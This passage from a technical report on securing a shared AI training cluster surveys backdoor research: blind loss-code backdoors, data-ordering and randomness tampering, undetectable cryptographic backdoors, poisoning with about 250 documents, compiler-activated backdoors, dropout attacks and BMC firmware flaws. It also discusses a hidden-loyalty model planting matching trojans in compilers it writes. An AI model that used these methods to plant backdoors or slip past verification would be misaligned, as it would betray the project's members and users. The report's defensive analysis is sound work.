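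Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The same Reproducible Builds report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 83% could still be built, and the rest failed mostly because other software they needed was no longer available. Of the successful rebuilds, 94% were still identical. A joint project that might want to investigate a model years later should therefore archive every tool and library as well as the training run's source code.

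### How far this works for AI software

Most of a training stack cannot reproduce a trojan by itself, so it doesn't need DDC. The members could check an ordinary C++ compiler with DDC, use that compiler to rebuild the machine learning compiler, and compare the result with the supplier's file. T wouldn't need to support accelerators. This should work for open projects such as Triton if their builds are reproducible, but some parts of AI software don't fit the method.

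Closed compilers and libraries are the most obvious problem, since a member cannot run the test without the source. Wheeler suggests that an organisation both sides trust could see the source in confidence, run the test and publish digital fingerprints of the source and the binary. In the three-state cluster, inspectors could do this at the design member's offices without taking the code away. They would still need to read the source, and Britain's long difficulty in matching Huawei's source to its binaries suggests that even matching the source to the binary would be slow.

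Frameworks also generate many compute kernels at run time, once the array sizes are known. The supplier never ships these kernels, so the members have no official file to compare them with. The members can check the program that generates the kernels. They can also save the kernels from a run and generate them again on a separate machine. That machine needs independently built software, or it could repeat the same tampering.

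Some of this software chooses a matrix multiplication kernel by timing several versions and keeping the fastest. A small delay can change which one is fastest, so two untampered machines could end up with different kernels. The members could record the choices from the original run and impose them on the second machine. They would also have to check that every candidate kernel gives correct results, because a tampered timer could make the software choose a bad one.

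The hardest part is the last translation into machine code. On Nvidia accelerators, open compilers such as Triton usually produce a documented intermediate code, which a closed Nvidia tool turns into the chip's instructions. Nvidia has not fully documented how those instructions are encoded, so an outsider would have to work out the encoding by experiment to replace the tool or inspect its output. Saved kernels and recorded timings look like ordinary engineering work by comparison. The members depend on the vendor's cooperation for this last translation.

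### Compilers written by AI

DDC has always been limited in practice because few compilers can serve as T, but AI may remove that limit. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, and that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

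Its main fault is that the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all optimisation turned off. This hardly matters for DDC, because T only has to produce one program that works. Its newness also helps, because an attacker who tampered with GCC years ago could not have put a matching trojan into a compiler that didn't exist yet. Wheeler recommended that defenders consider writing a private compiler and keeping it secret until the test. That was demanding in 2009, but a state can now do it very cheaply.

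As of February 2026, Carlini's compiler could not build current versions of GCC or Clang directly, because both need a C++ compiler and it handles only C. His list of the programs it can build includes neither. A tester might use it to build an old version of GCC, then use that to build newer ones in stages. Newer models could presumably write a C++ compiler, although that is a much bigger task.

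The new compiler is also less independent than "from scratch" suggests. The agents used GCC as a reference to find their mistakes. This seems a fairly small risk, because a trojan in GCC wouldn't copy itself into source code that the agents wrote. The assembler and linker are a bigger concern. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration because the new compiler's own versions were still buggy. Zimmermann's attack shows that tools at this level can carry a trojan by themselves. The new compiler is also written in Rust, so it has to be compiled with the Rust compiler, which normally relies on LLVM, the same code-generation software that Clang uses. If Clang were the suspect, T would have been compiled by a close relative of it.

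A compromised model could put a trojan into T while writing it, but that alone would not make a bad compiler pass the check. T's trojan would have to reproduce the one in A exactly, or the binaries would differ, so a model that had written only T would need information about what was in A. The danger is much greater if the same model, or another with the same hidden loyalty, also helped write or maintain A. This would be a common-mode failure, in which two supposedly independent systems share a fault because they share a cause.

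Wheeler considered a similar objection about human programmers, based on an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replied that a self-copying trojan is too elaborate for two teams to produce by accident. That is still true, but it is less reassuring when one model has written both compilers, because the model could have put the same trojan in both deliberately.

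The members can reduce this risk by reading T's source. A human reviewer reading a thousand lines a day, as assumed earlier, would need about 100 working days for 100,000 lines, though a compiler written to handle only s could be shorter. The members can also use more than one T. Each could commission its own compiler from a model that the others don't control, and build it with different tools. If A had a trojan, one clean T would be enough to produce a mismatch. But a member could rig its own T to raise a false alarm, so the rules would have to require each member to hand over its compiler afterwards and let the others repeat the test.

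## How control of a lower layer becomes control of a model's behaviour

Suppose the server member wants the finished model to write insecure code whenever it works for one particular government, and can tamper with a driver, a kernel library or a chip. Those components receive and return arrays of numbers. No single number represents insecure code or a government, and the behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together. Thompson had an easier job because his compiler could search for the text of the login program.

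The attacker first has to recognise the right job. A cluster runs many jobs, and tampering with the wrong one risks discovery for no gain. Array sizes and running time would probably reveal a large training run, but someone who alters a chip design may have to do it years before anyone chooses the model's architecture.

Knowing which numbers to change is harder. Random errors can ruin a model, but this attacker wants a particular behaviour. The usual way to find the changes that produce it is to compute gradients on examples of it, which is itself a training run. The attacker also needs a way to send instructions, since the target may change after the component ships. An update, the BMC or a marked passage in the training data could carry them, though the members can monitor all three. The change then has to survive post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers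 may alter the architecture for the next version.

Controlling a model's behaviour is easier from higher up the stack, where software handles whole training examples and their correct answers. An attacker who controls firmware or a driver therefore has little reason to tamper with raw numerical values, and could instead replace training code in memory, swap some of the text on its way to the accelerator, or supply chosen random numbers. The source code and the stored data would still look clean. A chip trojan gives an attacker the fewest options, unless its designer makes it programmable.

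### Effects that stay on the machine and effects that travel

Some tampering acts only while a model runs on the compromised machine. The weights on disk are clean, so a copy of the model behaves normally elsewhere. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) mention earlier attacks of this kind, in which malicious code runs beside a finished model and changes its weights in memory. They regard this as exceptionally strong access for an attacker, but a member that maintains the servers already has it.

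If an attacker tampers with a model during training, every copy of the weights contains the effects, including copies that members take home to run on machines they trust. The attacker needs access only during the training run.

| Check | Tampering while the model runs | Tampering during training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights file with a fingerprint taken after training | Misses changes made only in memory | Misses it, because the fingerprint comes from the tampered weights |
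| Run the same weights and inputs on an unrelated machine | Catches it if the inputs include the trigger | Misses it, because both machines give the same tampered answers |
| Repeat training steps on an unrelated machine | Misses it | Catches it if the repeated steps include tampered ones |
| Test the model for hidden behaviour | Works only on the compromised machine, and only if the tests include the trigger | Works on any machine, but only if the tests include the trigger |

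A project member who compared only the outputs of two machines could wrongly conclude that a server was safe when it had corrupted the model months earlier. Tampering during training is the bigger danger for a project that distributes copies of its model.

### Changing the loss

The framework derives the gradient from the measure of error, called the loss, so whoever controls the loss controls what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered only the code that calculates it. For each batch, their code copied examples in memory, added a trigger to the copies and gave them the attacker's labels. It then returned a combined loss:

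loss = α₀ · (error on the real examples) + α₁ · (error on the altered copies)

The rest of the training code was unchanged, and it then reduced both errors. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the data, the run or the finished model. The attacker therefore can't tune α₀ and α₁ by hand, so the code adjusts them automatically to keep one task from crowding out the other.

In one experiment, an 82-million-parameter language model learned to rate film reviews as positive or negative. The tampered model rated 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, compared with 53% for a normal model, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 91%. In another, a model that counted faces in photographs also learned to identify four chosen people, with 62% accuracy, when one pixel was switched off.

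The film reviews are closest to the server member's plan because the trigger occurs in ordinary text and nobody has to insert it. But choosing between two labels is far simpler than writing code with a subtle flaw, which would require the tampered component to carry or generate examples of flawed code.

The attack also slows training and uses more memory, since the model has to process the extra copies. Restricting the attack to a tenth of the batches reduced this overhead considerably. Developers who knew exactly how long each step should take might still notice, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that many frameworks have no such baseline.

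"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" proposes that an expert check and sign the computational graph, the list of operations that produces the loss, and that the software compare the graph with the signed version at every step. This defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. In a trusting-trust attack, a tampered compiler could compile the approved graph into kernels that do something else.

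### Choosing which genuine examples come next

A batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so two quite different batches can have nearly the same gradient. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues used this to plant a backdoor with unaltered images and correct labels (*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, 2021). They calculated the gradient that poisoned images would have produced, then searched the dataset for genuine images that gave a similar one.

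The attack was tested on a small image classifier with ten classes. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 91% of the time with full access to the model, 68% with only a stand-in model, and more than 99% when the attacker simply altered the images. Results varied widely between target classes, and a different trigger of the same size averaged 34% at best.

Shumailov and colleagues list the disk, the operating system, the storage manager and the sampling software as places where an attacker could control the selection and order of training examples. The disk seems an unlikely place to carry out the backdoor attack, because choosing the images requires computing gradients and a disk controller has very little computing power. The backdoor attack also repeats some images and omits others, so an accurate record of the examples used would expose it.

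Changing only the order of the training data is stealthier, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. Shumailov and colleagues reduced image classifiers to roughly random guessing by rearranging the images among batches. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that a hostile ordering at the start of training caused only a modest loss of accuracy, and that the model kept learning.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a much larger effect in a small model that learned modular arithmetic. Two fixed orders of the training examples led to 99.5% accuracy, while randomly shuffling the same examples gave 0.3% after 5,000 passes. Another order prevented learning. An audit of the examples would have found nothing wrong in any of these runs. This is a toy problem with an unusually regular structure, so it is weak evidence about language models. Either way, the members can agree on the order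 beforehand and check that the machines follow it.

### Choosing the random numbers

Training software uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in a technique called dropout, temporarily switch off parts of the network. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with a widely used generator by changing one bit in every 64. They targeted a safety check that repeatedly adds random noise to an input to certify how large a disturbance the model can withstand. The certified figure was wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the standard tests from NIST, the US standards agency. The attack misleads inspectors about the model's robustness without giving the model a new behaviour.

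Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that tampered randomness can plant a backdoor as well. They used a simple kind of classifier that gives one of two answers:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers fixed before training, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret k and draws the gᵢ so that they look ordinary but gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the answer. Because k is small, the altered input looks almost the same as the original. In the paper's example, a bank's model approves a loan that it would otherwise have refused.

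An inspector who has all the weights and training data still cannot efficiently tell this classifier from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Because the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, a member who verified every step of the calculation, but not the random numbers, would accept the model.

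The guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable to an inspector with the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer and fixed random features. The attacker also has to alter the input, and anyone who compares one altered input with the original learns k. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Their other construction works on any classifier by adding a check for a secret digital signature, but it is undetectable only to people who cannot inspect the model. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), inspectors could easily find the added logic in the weights.

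Later research has removed some of these limits:

- Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference from clean models, though they did not try to reproduce the proof that detection is hard.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks, but the first layer still has to stay random and untrained. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. They also note that in the cosine version, someone without k can efficiently find even stronger manipulations.
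- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, wrote a backdoor directly into the weights of trained image classifiers. It worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images. Their proof compares the result with a copy of the model that has random noise in its weights, so a member who had the original weights could still see the change.

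Kalavasis and colleagues have a construction that covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the cryptography behind it far from practical.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) helps explain why an attacker might want access to a lower layer rather than to the data. It proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can recover the rule by running the same training, though getting those examples may be difficult in practice. The proof does not apply to an attacker who controls the randomness or writes to the weights directly, which a supplier of drivers or firmware could do.

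The members can protect the randomness with little extra work. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Each of the three states could commit to a secret number before seeing the others', and the combination would be unpredictable as long as one state was honest. Any member could then recompute the initial weights and compare them with the machine's before training starts.

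### How much data an attacker would have to replace

A compromised storage system, network card or driver could also poison the data in transit and leave the stored copy clean. The 250-document experiment mentioned earlier indicates roughly how much data would have to be changed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million parameters up, while 100 were too few.

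The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The poison makes up about one token in 620,000. If 1,000 servers had shared the run equally, each would have handled 260 million tokens, so a single compromised server could have delivered all the poison by replacing 0.16% of its tokens. At four bytes per token, the poison takes up less than 2 megabytes. Nobody has shown that the same number of poisoned documents would still be enough in a run 100 times as long, but if it were, the poison would make up only one token in 62 million.

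The members could fingerprint each batch when it reaches the server and compare it with the stored data. This would expose a tampered disk or network card, but it might miss a tampered driver, which could change the batch after the check.

The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues also made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the main run survive realistic post-training, or whether complicated behaviours need more documents. Teaching a model to write insecure code for one government would be much harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, because the model must recognise the customer and write code that works but contains a flaw.

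None of these experiments used a frontier model, and none started from firmware or a chip. The attackers worked in software or had direct access to the data or weights, so they avoided much of the difficulty of attacking from a lower layer. Post-training may be the biggest remaining obstacle for an outsider who has only one chance to tamper. It is less of an obstacle for the server member, whose machines would probably run the post-training too.

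## Tampering through machine learning compilers and closed kernel libraries

Developers let machine learning compilers change a model's results slightly to make it run faster, whereas a compiler that changed the balances calculated by a bank's software would have a bug. Inspectors therefore expect a compiled model's results to differ slightly from those of the model as written, and someone could hide tampering among these differences.

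### From a line of code to machine instructions

Suppose the training code multiplies a matrix of inputs x by a matrix of weights w, adds a vector b and sets negative results to zero. In PyTorch this takes one short expression, relu(x @ w + b). Each number in the matrix product is itself a long sum:

y_ij = x_i1 · w_1j + x_i2 · w_2j + … + x_in · w_nj

On an Nvidia accelerator, the expression typically goes through these stages:

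| Stage | What happens | What can legitimately change |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch records a graph of operations: multiply, add, set negatives to zero | Nothing yet |
| Compiler front end | The compiler merges neighbouring operations into one, which is called fusion | Some rounding steps disappear, and the compiler works out some constants in advance |
| Kernel selection | The compiler writes a kernel or takes one from a library, often after timing several | Different kernels add the same numbers in different orders |
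| Compiler back end | The compiler splits the matrices into blocks and shares them among many arithmetic units | The order of additions and, where the settings allow it, the precision of the numbers |
| Final translation | Nvidia's closed tool ptxas turns a documented intermediate code, PTX, into the chip's own instructions | The choice and order of instructions |

The order of additions matters because computers round. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000:

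(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The hardware has followed its rules in both cases. Training software usually stores numbers in 16 or 8 bits to save time and memory, which makes rounding errors larger. A member that compares a kernel's output with the textbook answer therefore has to allow some tolerance.

### A clean compiler that switches on a backdoor

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an attacker can use this freedom without touching the compiler. If M is a model before compilation and C is the compiled version, there are three ways in which the two could be equivalent:

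- They give exactly the same numbers for every possible input: C(x) = M(x).
- They make the same decision for every possible input, even if the numbers differ slightly.
- They make the same decision on every input that somebody has tested.

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, and ran 100 inputs through each version. The numerical outputs never matched exactly, but they differed by less than a millionth, and the classifications were always the same. This doesn't show that the versions agree on every input, and the attack relies on an input that nobody has tested.

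Its mechanism turns a minute difference into a different answer. Neural networks contain activation functions, which often output zero for any value below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose a trigger that gave an early neuron slightly different values before and after compilation, then put the threshold between the two. With invented numbers:

| | Neuron's value | Threshold | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
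| Before compilation | 0.8000001 | 0.8000002 | Off |
| After compilation | 0.8000003 | 0.8000002 | On |

They then trained the later layers to give the attacker's answer when the neuron was on and the normal answer when it was off. The neuron stays off for ordinary inputs in both versions. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image. An early neuron may receive input only from that patch, which would explain why the trigger worked on almost any image.

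The main experiment used six image classifiers with 0.65 to 21 million parameters, the same three compilers and the same two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time across the 36 combinations. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The tampered models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a developer with no clean model to compare against would have little reason to notice.

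Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models, but found clear anomalies in models with a conventional backdoor. The uncompiled models had no working backdoor for the detectors to find, so testing a model only before compilation can't rule out a backdoor in the compiled version that a project deploys.

Chen and colleagues also built a version that worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch compiled the model for a GPU, but only at chance level in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. In the three-state cluster, a member that could edit the weights might therefore target one partner's machines. The other partners could test their own compiled copies with the trigger and find no effect. Diverse double-compiling would not help, because the attack doesn't alter the compiler.

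Further training weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. On two models with ten classes, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 24% and 18%, still above the 10% or so expected by chance. The attacker also has to predict roughly how the victim will compile the model, and a compiler update might disable the backdoor. The attack worked on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, but they were only classifying text. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) investigates whether a similar attack could work on large language models, which also pass through several layers of optimisation.

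In the paper's other main result, the researchers tested 100 of the most downloaded image models from the site Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found inputs on which ordinary compilation changed the model's answer, with no attacker involved. They searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny difference could change the answer, and kept the parts of each image that mattered as triggers. These triggers were large, and a switch between two nearly tied answers gives an attacker much less control than a planted backdoor.

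### When the compiler or a training operation is malicious

A malicious compiler can backdoor a model without changing its weights. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler to add a trigger detector and a switch to any model it compiled. When the detector found the trigger, the switch replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. The backdoor worked every time in their tests and had no effect on clean inputs.

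One trigger was a pattern in the number of words or word fragments between uses of "and". A writer could fit it into natural text, and in the demonstration it stopped a classifier from flagging a violent threat as harmful. The pattern had seven gaps of up to nine positions each, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no matches. A computer could try all of them, so this trigger stays hidden only from defenders who don't know the scheme. The image trigger made barely visible changes to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Nobody could search that many, even knowing how the trigger worked.

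Retraining doesn't remove this backdoor, because the compiler adds it again the next time the model is compiled. Recompiling with a clean compiler does remove it. The backdoor affects only the compiled program, so members who took the weights home and compiled them with their own tools would be safe from it. They would not be safe from the backdoor that Chen and colleagues built, because it is carried in the weights.

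Neither attack changes what a model learns. To do that, a tampered compiler or library would have to interfere with training, and *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) shows that a small change to dropout might be enough. Dropout normally switches off randomly chosen units of the network. The attack chooses the units deliberately, but it switches off the usual number and leaves the other values correct, so a check of the operation's inputs and outputs finds nothing wrong.

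The crudest version always switched off the most active units, which reduced three image classifiers to random or near-random guessing. A subtler version biased the model towards one class by letting a small group of neurons learn almost entirely from a few examples of that class. In this attack's best result, on a dataset with 100 classes, the model was right only 47% of the time when it answered "apple", compared with 82% for normal models. Its overall accuracy was 61.2%, against an average of 60.9% for normal training, so checking overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

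Some biased choices have less effect. When Yuan and colleagues switched off the first half of every batch, accuracy fell by only about three points. The attack on a chosen class also requires the correct label of each example, which a low-level component may not have. A variant without labels worked too, but the attacker could not choose the class. The experiments all used small image models, and many large language models do not use dropout in their main training run.

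More broadly, nobody can tell whether a single random choice was malicious. If the members generate the random numbers together, as described earlier, they can recompute which units dropout should have switched off. They would also have to agree on the generator. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that implementations vary between frameworks, and even between types of hardware within one framework. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. But it works above the compiler, so a tampered kernel could still discard the numbers it received.

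### Two innocent cases

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and one of them was in a compiler. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic deployed a change on 25 August to improve how the model selected its next token. The change triggered a hidden bug in Google's XLA compiler on TPUs, which affected a fast, approximate operation for finding the most likely tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

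Anthropic had the model, the code and complaints from many users, but it did not announce that it had found the causes until 12 September, according to the incident log *Model output quality* (2025). The bugs overlapped, which made the causes harder to find. In a passage that InfoQ quotes, Anthropic wrote that "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates." A backdoor that waited for a rare trigger would have produced no complaints to investigate.

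Roune, who led software development for the third generation of TPUs at Google, thinks that the operation with the bug was new and hadn't received enough tests, but considers XLA's test suite as a whole the most comprehensive of any machine learning compiler. During work on the previous generation, the TPUs that Google used to test XLA would have ranked among the world's five fastest supercomputers if the ranking had allowed low-precision arithmetic. Someone hiding a fault in a compiler would probably also choose a new, rarely tested operation.

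The other case concerns ptxas, the closed tool at the end of Nvidia's compilation process. *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* (2025), by Henry Zhu (maknee), compares two compilations of the same kernel that differ only in the kernel's name. ptxas produced different machine code when the name contained "cutlass", which is also the name of Nvidia's open library of matrix code. *CUDA black magic*, by dsl-learn, provides a pair of intermediate files that differ only in the function name, so that others can repeat the comparison.

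The intermediate code differed only in the name. In the final machine code, ptxas had chosen some different instructions, ordered them differently and used 214 registers (the chip's fastest storage slots) instead of 188. One matrix multiplication example ran 20% slower without these changes, while other programs ran at about the same speed or slower with them. maknee ran many real projects both ways and they all passed their checks, so this looks like an ordinary optimisation that Nvidia intended for its own library.

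ptxas, a closed tool used by much of the AI industry, recognised particular programs and treated them differently. The reason was harmless, but the behaviour is relevant to security because Thompson's compiler had to do the same thing. Users had to discover this by experiment. If ptxas had produced code that gave a rare wrong answer, instead of faster code, a speed test would not have exposed the error.

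### Which vendors publish their software

The four main vendors differ most in the last steps before machine code:

| Vendor | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CUTLASS; Triton also supports its chips | ptxas, its newer counterpart tileiras, and the ready-made libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN |
| AMD | The compiler down to machine code, most kernel libraries and manuals for the instruction set | Mainly firmware |
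| Google | The shared part of XLA and its test suite | The part of the compiler that produces TPU instructions |
| Huawei | Most of CANN, its software for Ascend chips, under a plan announced in 2025 | The compiler itself, which the plan opened only at its interfaces |

AMD's software is the easiest of the four to inspect. A member could rebuild AMD's compiler to check it, which is not possible with ptxas. Being easier to inspect doesn't necessarily make AMD's software safer.

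Open frameworks can also come to depend on closed tools for good practical reasons. PyTorch lists three criteria for adding a new way of generating kernels to its compiler. The addition must not be a burden to maintain (unless the vendor commits to helping), must not slow down compilation and must produce faster kernels. A joint project would probably want to add a fourth criterion, that outsiders can inspect the tool.

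### What the defences leave unchecked

Members could read the machine code. Clifford and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that their malicious compiler had infected. The program's top-level structure looked the same, and the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. The added functions had revealing names, but an attacker could have removed those names, and 114 other functions had no meaningful names anyway. Clifford and colleagues concluded that an inspector would probably need to know the attack in advance. AI systems can now read far more code than a human analyst, so this conclusion may be too pessimistic. Even a perfect reading would miss the backdoor from Chen and colleagues, because every instruction in the compiled program is legitimate. On Nvidia chips, the inspector also has to interpret instructions that Nvidia hasn't fully documented. Somebody could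 also change the kernel in GPU memory after the inspection.

Developers can check compiled code without understanding its machine code by comparing its results with those of a slow reference implementation. Roune recommends a reference that runs on an ordinary processor and is simple enough for people to trust. The two versions add numbers in different orders, so the comparison has to allow small differences, which an attacker could exploit. Suppose it accepts any gradient within ε of the reference. In the simplest form of training, with step size η, random errors of about that size would move a weight by roughly η · ε · √T over T steps. An attacker who pushed every error in the same direction could move it by η · ε · T, which is a thousand times as far after a million steps. Training would correct some of this drift, because later gradients push against changes that make predictions worse,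 but it might not correct a change that affected only the model's response to the trigger.

Rare triggers are a bigger problem, because comparison with a reference reveals a wrong answer only on inputs that somebody runs through both versions. Clifford and colleagues note that a related method, rewriting a model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers and comparing the results, would miss their backdoor for the same reason.

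The members could instead check real inputs during use. Clifford and colleagues suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise added, and looking for completely different answers. This doubles the computation, and a better trigger could survive the noise. Comparing the model's answers with those of a copy built with an unrelated compiler would be a stronger check, because the trigger would have to work in both versions to go undetected.

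Replacing closed libraries removes some of the code that members must trust. Nvidia presents the open-source Triton as a middle ground between cuDNN's ready-made kernels and CUTLASS's detailed control. A project could use Triton instead of many closed kernels, probably with some loss of speed, but on Nvidia hardware ptxas usually still does the final translation. Open code also needs careful review. In one ImpNet scenario, a contributor offers a compiler project support for a new chip and hides the backdoor in that code. Automatic tools that look for common programming errors would miss the backdoor because the code wouldn't contain such errors.

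A proof that a compiler is correct would cover every input, including the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe a method for checking transformations in MLIR, a toolkit for building such compilers. The method handles only a limited set of transformations and looks mainly for logic errors, whereas reordered additions follow the rules of computer arithmetic. The members would therefore first have to decide what "correct" means. Requiring the compiled model to match the original bit for bit would block the attack that uses an unmodified compiler, but it would also rule out many of the optimisations that make the compiler worth using.

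A looser requirement could allow each operation a small error:

|C(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for every input x

Such a proof would still catch ImpNet if ε were small, because the switch changes the answer completely. It might not catch the attack by Chen and colleagues if it applied only to single operations. The early layer can stay within ε and still push one neuron across its threshold, after which the later layers correctly calculate the attacker's answer. A proof about the whole model would have to include its weights, so the members would need a new proof each time the weights changed. They would also have to trust the program that checks the proof and the chip that runs that program.

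## Firmware and management controllers in AI servers

Even if a member rebuilt every compiler and library from clean source, its servers would still run a lot of firmware that somebody else wrote. Much of this firmware runs on small, separate processors, where software on the main processor can't easily inspect it. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most important of these processors for security because it can control most of the others.

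### What a management controller can reach

A BMC can control a server that is switched off because it has its own processor, memory, operating system and network connection, and draws power whenever the server is plugged in.

| What the BMC reaches | Ordinary use | What a hostile maintainer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Restart a crashed server | Force a restart at a chosen moment |
| Screen and keyboard | Repair a server remotely | Type commands into the server |
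| Boot firmware, the first code the main processor runs | Install fixes and change settings | Switch off protections before the operating system starts |
| Update channels | Install firmware on other devices | Install tampered firmware or hold back a fix |
| Main memory, on some boards | Diagnose faults | Read or change programs and data while they are in use |

Whether a management controller can access the server's main memory depends on how the manufacturer wired the board. In 2018, researchers from Airbus and the security firm Synacktiv showed that code on iLO 4, a management controller made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), could read and write that memory.

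Tampered BMC firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks, because it is stored on a separate flash chip. It may also survive firmware updates, since the old firmware usually installs the new version.

Administrators send commands to the BMC over a separate network, an arrangement called out-of-band management. Cluster users submit jobs to the main operating system, and their security software monitors only that system. They might notice a restart, but it would look like routine maintenance. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports on research that calls IPMI, the usual protocol for controlling BMCs, a "sanctioned backdoor". In the three-state cluster, the server member holds the BMC passwords as part of its job, so its staff wouldn't have to break in.

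### Accelerators, network cards and drives

An accelerator usually accepts only firmware updates that its designer has signed. The server member would therefore find it hard to replace the firmware, but the design member could do so easily because it holds the signing key.

Network cards can often read and write main memory without involving the main processor, which makes transfers faster. Many AI servers use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. A compromised DPU may therefore be able to change a program in the server's memory. In 2010, Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of the French security agency ANSSI remotely took control of a Broadcom network card and used it to compromise its host computer.

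A drive's firmware controls what data the computer receives when it reads a file. In 2013, the engineer Jeroen Domburg modified a hard drive's firmware so that it changed a password file as the computer read it, leaving the copy on the disk unchanged. A drive could alter training data the same way, and operators might not notice unless they check each batch's hash after reading it.

### Flaws in management firmware

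NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), a supplier to much of the server industry. The team had no source code, only a copy of the firmware taken from a device. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw gave control of the BMC without a login. From a compromised BMC, the researchers got into the main operating system without a user's password and switched off Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a server from starting altered software. The firmware lacked several protections that are standard in modern operating systems, which made the exploits easier to write. AMI received the details and fixed the flaws.

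In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium reported another flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, CVE-2024-54085, which let an attacker bypass the BMC's login remotely. It received the maximum severity score of 10. The affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, an AI server built for eight Nvidia accelerators. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, making it the first BMC flaw listed there.

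Flaws in signature checks are more relevant to a joint project, since the checks are supposed to restrain people who already have access. Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, released a fix in January 2025 for a flaw that let altered BMC firmware pass its signature check. In September 2025 the security firm Binarly reported that an attacker could get around the fix (CVE-2025-7937), and described a second bypass (CVE-2025-6198). In both cases, the update file influenced which parts of the firmware the check examined, so an attacker could point the check at clean data and put altered code elsewhere. Both flaws require administrator access to the BMC, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but the server member already has it.

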